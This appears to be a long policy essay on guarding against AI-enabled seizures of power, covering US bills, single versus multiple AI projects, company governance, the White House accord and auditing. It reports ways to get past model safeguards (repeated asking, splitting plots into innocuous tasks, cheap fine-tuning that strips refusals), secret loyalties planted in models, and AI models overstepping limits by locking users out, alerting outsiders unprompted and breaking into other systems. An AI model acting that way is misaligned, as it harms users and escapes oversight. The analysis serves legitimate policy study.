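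Suppose a chief executive used an obedient AI to blackmail legislators and take over a government without violence. The plan would probably fall outside the definition, because the AI would be under human control and there might be no injuries. Secret loyalties are harder to classify. The laws require developers to report some models that deceive them, but it is unclear whether a model deceives its developer when the developer's chief executive has told it to lie.

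The California and New York laws also do little about misuse by a president, because both exclude the lawful activity of the federal government. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an administration could write contract terms that avoid some of the law's duties. New York's law applies only to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so it apparently does not cover a government agency that trains its own model.

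A secretive start-up could also avoid most of the duties. If it spent billions of dollars of investors' money but sold nothing, its revenue would stay below the $500 million threshold. As long as it kept its model to itself, it would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework or a report on the model.

New York requires privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, but the threshold for publicly traded companies is 50%. Since Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, even an owner as large as Amazon would fall below that threshold, although securities filings reveal some of these holdings.

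The laws do contain useful provisions. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased models from insider tampering, which is how someone would install a secret loyalty. California also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. Legislators could extend these provisions to power concentration by adding it to the definition of catastrophic risk and removing the exceptions for federal contracts.

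### Sharing the wealth from AI

If AI replaced most workers, people might keep some economic power by owning part of it. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would use a one-time tax to move half the stock of the largest US AI companies into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, estimates that a 5% yearly dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses.

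Few of these companies pay shareholders close to 5% of their value each year, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, which would gradually reduce its votes. Existing owners would lose half their holdings, which could discourage investment and would bring lawsuits. Companies might also move abroad or form new businesses that the tax did not cover.

Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Any four members could then control half of the stock in every leading AI company, so a bill meant to take power from a few executives could give it to an even smaller group of officials.

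A government could reduce this danger by giving shares to citizens or holding non-voting shares itself. Citizens would receive income but have little influence over the companies. Poor people might also sell their shares quickly, which would concentrate ownership again.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, so such payments can last for decades. But the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A payment that politicians can reduce gives people income, but it doesn't give them the power that workers and soldiers have to refuse to cooperate.

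### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill therefore covers a danger that the state laws leave out.

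The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before building advanced systems and obtain its approval before releasing them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists abilities that the bill treats as warning signs, such as deceiving people, modifying its own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

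The best argument for a ban is that nobody can use a system to seize power if it is never built. A ban would also spare regulators from having to detect a secret loyalty in a system smarter than they are. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, even though it would stop much of their employers' work.

A ban would delay whatever good superintelligence might do, and a broad reading of the definition could cover AI already on sale. A ban could also leave other countries to develop superintelligence. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department and the State Department seek such an agreement. At the United Nations that month, President Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and he rejected any "globalist scheme to control"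 AI.

A determined president might ask for a secret military exception, which would concentrate power far more than open competition would. The department's power to approve or refuse every advanced model would also give lobbyists a strong reason to try to influence it. Cappelletti explains that Casar and Sanders are unlikely to get the bill through a Republican Congress. Reason reported in November that Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

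Limiting hardware would be easier to enforce, because a large data centre is hard to hide. In March, Sanders had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. But a halt to construction alone would protect companies that already have data centres from newcomers that need to build them. A moratorium would reduce concentration only if it also limited how companies used their existing chips.

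### One project or many?

If governments allow development to continue, they must decide whether to encourage several AI projects or combine them into one. The case for a single supervised project is strongest where one accident or theft could do enormous harm. Without rivals, its managers could take months to test a model. They could also concentrate the best security staff in one place, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. Cotra recognises that keeping several companies equally capable leaves less time for safety work, because it makes the race closer.

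The case for having several AI projects is that if there were only one, a single group could capture it. Davidson and colleagues argue that secret loyalties would be harder to find in a single project, because its own auditors might rely on disloyal AI to look for them. A single project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it would have no competitors to lose customers to. Every army and agency that used its AI would have the same weakness.

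Having several projects instead of one can raise the risk of theft but lower the risk of a takeover. Suppose each project has a 5% chance that someone steals its best model and a 10% chance that a small group captures it. With five equal and independent projects instead of one, the chance of at least one theft rises from 5% to 23%. If a group would need to capture three of the five to take over, the chance of a takeover falls from 10% to about 1%.

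Spreading development therefore adds about 18 percentage points of theft risk and removes about 9 points of takeover risk. It is the better choice if a takeover would be at least twice as bad as a theft. That seems likely if the takeover would be permanent and the theft would not, but the thief might be a foreign autocrat planning a takeover. The result would change if the projects were not independent, or if one got so far ahead that capturing it alone was enough for a takeover.

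### Designs in between

A country could centralise only the most dangerous work. One project might train the largest models, while several companies held licences to adapt them and sell access. Licensing would preserve some competition, though every licensee's version would inherit any secret loyalty in the original model. Davidson and colleagues prefer a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation. They also suggest that legislators approve the project's senior appointments and that courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries oversee it.

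In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply a similar idea to AI policy in general. They favour dividing authority among many institutions, as a federal constitution does, so that citizens, companies and the state can check one another. They assume a liberal democracy, and their model would offer little help where one ruler already controls the courts and the legislature.

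A multinational project would add checks that no single president could remove. Each member country could hold something essential, such as chips, data centres or one of several keys needed to run the best model. In the Acemoglu–Egorov–Sonin model, three partners of similar strength can restrain each other, but an unequal pair cannot. A multinational project would also make decisions more slowly and give spies more opportunities.

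Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent. It set up a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians to oversee the development of nuclear weapons, and the United States and Britain promised not to use these weapons against another country without each other's consent. But in 1946, once the United States had the bomb and needed little help, Congress sharply restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. A multinational AI project would face the same danger if one member could copy the model and continue alone. The other members would be safer if the chips and the model stayed divided among countries after the project succeeded.

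While several companies remain close in capability, governments have good reason to keep development spread among them and supervise each one. Governments can combine projects later, but a single project's leaders may refuse to break it up. If one company were about to leave its competitors behind, governments could only choose between a monopoly under public supervision and one without it, and legislators would need to have written the rules before then.

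## Can AI companies bind themselves and their systems?

Many of the laws that could prevent a takeover are still proposals, so the public relies heavily on AI companies' voluntary promises. Companies have written limits into their models, given outsiders a say in who runs them and signed an accord with the president. The people who made these promises may have meant them, but they or their successors may feel differently once keeping a promise would prevent them from gaining a permanent lead.

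### When does a promise restrain anyone?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds, because others will then believe them. A promise restrains a group only if outsiders would notice a breach, a breach would hurt the group, and the group cannot cancel the promise on its own.

Let g be what a company would gain by breaking a promise, p the chance that outsiders would notice, and L what the company would lose if they did. The company should expect to lose by secretly breaking the promise if p × L is greater than g. If it could instead cancel the promise openly and lose k, then k must also be greater than g for keeping the promise to be in its interest.

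Suppose a company has promised not to train a model that would be worth $2 billion to it. If it trained the model anyway and was caught, it would lose $10 billion in fines and customers. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1 billion, so cheating pays. Inspections that raise the chance to 30% bring the expected loss to $3 billion, and cheating no longer pays. But if the board can withdraw the promise and lose only $500 million in goodwill, it will do so, and the company will train the model.

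A company's promises are least reliable when the stakes are high, because the company cannot lose more than it has, while a permanent lead in AI might be worth far more than the company is today. Someone who expects that courts and customers will eventually be unable to punish them has even less to fear from breaking a promise.

### What the rules for AI models say about power

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists a few things the model must never do, whoever asks. One is to help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether the power is legitimate. It should consider whether people are gaining power fairly, for example by winning an election, or through fraud or coercion; whether courts, voters or the press could still hold them to account; and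 whether they are acting openly.

Anthropic reasons that past power grabs needed "many human hands", so Claude should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life, and called for humanity to stay in control of how people use and shape AI. These are mostly commitments about what OpenAI will allow, while Anthropic's rule goes further by instructing the model to refuse its own developer.

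Both companies want their models to refuse without fighting back. Under the constitution, Claude may stop helping if Anthropic's leadership engages in extreme misconduct, but it should not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist retraining. The Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of the law. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when testers gave it wide powers and told it to act boldly, sometimes locked users out of their computers and emailed journalists or the police about apparent wrongdoing. A model that did this by mistake could do a great deal of harm, which is a good reason for caution. But the same caution means that a developer can overcome any refusal by retraining the model.

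### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse orders that would break important laws. They call an agent that serves its user faithfully but ignores the law an "AI henchman". They would give AI agents legal duties but no rights, and they want governments to require proof that an agent follows the law before it takes on a powerful public role.

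Holding AI systems to the law has two advantages over holding them to a standard that a company writes for itself. Legislatures and courts make the law, so a developer cannot change it alone, and outsiders can test a model against cases that courts have already decided.

A president can do dangerous things legally, for instance under emergency powers, and a group that controls the legislature can change the law first. Courts may also need months to settle what the law is. Anthropic's constitution tries to cover such cases by asking Claude to value checks and balances even where no law requires them. But "legitimate" is a much vaguer standard than "legal", and two honest people may disagree about whether a particular president has acted legitimately. A developer could use both standards, requiring every request to be legal and the most serious ones to be legitimate as well.

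### Do models refuse?

Researchers have more evidence on how models respond to requests for ordinary wrongdoing than on whether they would refuse to help with a coup. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to report dice rolls on someone else's behalf, where higher numbers earned more money. When the instructions were plainly to cheat, the models obeyed much more often than the people did. An explicit ban on cheating in that task worked better than a general reminder to be honest. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and lying about dice is far less serious than helping with a coup, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will have a typical person's scruples.

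Newer models have stronger safeguards, but people can still get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though doing so was getting harder. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

Copies of an AI model are also less likely than people to decide independently whether to refuse, and a test of a single conversation would miss this difference. If a plot needs 1,000 officials and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, at least one will almost certainly refuse and perhaps warn others. If the plot instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, each with the same 1% chance, the copies are likely to make the same decision, so the chance that any of them refuses may be little more than 1%.

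A plotter can also keep asking, because a model usually starts each conversation afresh, whereas an official who refused would remember the request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting help at least once. The plotter might also split the work into small tasks that don't look suspicious, such as writing a staffing plan and listing radio stations.

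### Protecting the rules from the developer

A developer can remove its model's safeguards, while an outsider has to find a way past them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers also have good reasons to make versions with different limits. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs a model that will read about weapons. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they work with classified material. But Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so the public cannot learn from it how a specialised model behaves.

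These rules therefore do badly on the commitment test. The document is public, but the training is not, and the company that wrote the rules can change them. Davidson and colleagues' recommendations to developers would mostly raise the chance that someone notices a breach. They want the rules against helping with coups to appear in government contracts as well as in model specifications. They also say that AI systems that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone evade security. They recommend that several independent groups try to make each model break its rules, and that auditors examine its training data and code as well as the model.

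They also recommend security strong enough to stop senior executives from obtaining a version without limits. A company could, for example, require two people from different departments to approve any change to the training code, and send a record of each change to an outside auditor. A chief executive could still order staff to dismantle the system, but giving the order would alert people. Companies should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute. Training a disloyal model in secret is harder if someone outside the company expects an account of how its chips were used.

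Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They expect government oversight to be harder to remove, because the company cannot cancel it alone. Other measures should last longer if they impose little burden and people inside the company understand why they exist, because an executive can easily find an innocent reason to abolish a burdensome and unpopular security rule.

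### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some companies have tried to bind their leaders by dividing control. The best-known current example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors and is meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit when that conflicts with profit. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it had five trustees, who could not own shares in the company and would choose their own successors.

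The trustees can act without worrying about their own money, and outsiders can see whom they put on the board. But the 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case an untried arrangement went wrong, which is reasonable, but it may also allow the people the trust restrains to cancel it.

If the change needed 75% of the votes, the seven co-founders, whose special share carries 50.1%, would need about half of the rest. Employees and friendly investors might supply them, especially if the trustees had just threatened the value of everyone's shares. The founders' control lets them easily block a change they dislike and makes it considerably easier to pass one they want.

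The trust also faces the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they could legally dismiss the chief executive but lacked the support to make the dismissal last. Its trustees don't own the chips or employ the engineers. They would have a better chance if they told staff in advance what would lead them to act, because employees who expected a dismissal and knew the reasons for it would be less likely to threaten to leave.

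### The founders' wealth

In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei confirmed that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. Amodei argues that wealthy people have a duty to help with the inequality that AI may cause.

The pledge reduces the financial motive for breaking other promises. A founder who gains $1 billion from a reckless decision would keep only $200 million. But it doesn't reduce other motives, such as wanting to be first or being certain of being the right person to hold the technology.

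Anthropic's founders could give away most of their fortunes and keep all the votes attached to their special share, because that share has no economic value. A founder who gave away 80% of $20 billion would still have $4 billion, which is 160 times what Marc Andreessen gave to Leading the Future. Donating can also bring influence, because the donor chooses who gets the money. If charities that study AI safety came to rely on gifts of Anthropic stock, they would have a reason to hope that its price kept rising.

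Outsiders would struggle to prove a breach, since a donor who has not yet given can always say the gift will come later. The pledge would be more binding if the founders had already transferred the shares to charities they did not control.

A suggestion in Amodei's essay is more relevant but has received less attention. He names AI companies as a danger and doubts that ordinary company governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, can cope with them. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to build up private stocks of military hardware, not to let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their AI products as propaganda for themselves. The promise about compute would restrict what a secret loyalty requires, but it would have little effect without inspectors.

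### The White House accord

The most prominent promise to outsiders is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Several of them are bitter rivals, and Brockman and Anthropic had funded opposing political campaigns that year. Microsoft and Amazon, which own large stakes in the leading developers, did not sign.

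The two-page text sets out four layers of control. It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on the first deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company promised | Who does the work | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment | Company staff | A plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
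| A team that checks whether the controls work | Company staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent audit of the controls | A firm that the company hires | Hire the firm by 31 December 2026 |
| Oversight by an independent committee of the board | The company's own directors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls have to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems. That last point came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The text does not mention misuse by a company's own leaders. An auditor might treat a secret loyalty as a failure of alignment, but the companies have not promised to look for one.

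The deadlines make some breaches visible. By January, anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they report their findings to the board.

### Who audits the auditors?

The accord leaves open who may carry out an audit and what makes an auditor independent. Desai, who heads an assessment firm, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it examines, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of the report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second auditor makes a similar case and argues that such rules would also stop careless firms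 from undercutting careful ones. The gap they describe is real, although both work for companies that sell audits and would profit from demand for accredited auditors.

An experiment in India shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how the experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

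AI companies could pay into a fund and let an independent body assign their auditors. Checking an AI system for hidden loyalties would be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, because there is no standard test that a second auditor could repeat. But an auditor who did not depend on the company for next year's contract would have less reason to avoid looking.

In 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. O'Brien and Miller noted then that some of these called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, a gap that remains three years later.

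### Morally binding

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the government announced no means of enforcing it. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also quotes him as arguing that the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. This is a fair point about expertise, but that difficulty is also a reason to worry about letting companies judge themselves.

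Defenders see the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and the text allows that Congress might later turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Companies can also adopt a voluntary standard in weeks and revise it as the technology changes, whereas Congress had failed for years to pass anything comparable.

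Critics think the companies' incentives are the problem. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that the danger can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race dynamics that lead developers to put the public at risk. A New York Times report on the day of the signing supports this view. According to the report, OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing in emails, and the company did not act on staff warnings about security months before one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI already had internal safety staff, so the additional internal team that the accord requires would not help much if executives could ignore it too.

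The government could still punish a company that broke its word. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials can hurt a company without a new law. But discretionary punishment is a poor substitute for enforcement, since a president could overlook an ally's breach and penalise a critic for a smaller one.

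Existing law offers a steadier way to hold companies to their promises. The FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers, and it has long used this power against businesses that broke their published privacy promises. Facebook paid $5 billion in such a case in 2019. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investors could also sue if it misled them about its safety practices. Both kinds of lawsuit work best against specific statements, such as a promise to hire a named auditor by a certain date. A promise to be responsible could not support a case, so companies have a legal reason to keep their promises vague.

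### The promise to pause

A clear promise can also fail if the company can withdraw it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026, it dropped this commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic said that stopping alone would do little good if competitors continued, and could put the least careful developers in front. It had also found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model was dangerous enough to require stricter measures. Governments had not passed the rules it had hoped would bind everyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular risk reports. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

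These reasons deserve weight, but they were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and no law bound them. A promise to stop is only worth making if it holds when stopping is expensive. The narrower promise is also harder to check, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and how large the risk is, and rivals do not reveal their best internal models.

The change was public, so the pledge was at least visible. Withdrawing it drew criticism, including in the November statement against Anthropic, but investors still bought the company's shares that month. In the commitment test, k was therefore small.

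Meanwhile, Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of its obligations to compute suppliers, and courts would enforce them. It needs revenue from ever better models to pay these bills, so its most binding commitments make a pause more expensive.

Amodei still argues for both voluntary restraint and government regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he calls voluntary measures a "no-brainer" and expects governments will also have to act to some extent, though he wants their rules to be as light as the evidence allows. By September 2026 he had become the most prominent executive calling for the industry to slow down.

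A joint promise could survive even though Anthropic's own did not. If each developer agreed to pause only while the others did, none would fall behind by keeping its word. Each would need proof that the rest had stopped, perhaps from inspectors with access to data centres, and competition authorities would have to accept rivals agreeing to hold back a product. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could negotiate a joint promise at those meetings. They could also use the meetings to set standards that favour themselves and shut out newcomers, which is a good reason for the government to publish what they decide.
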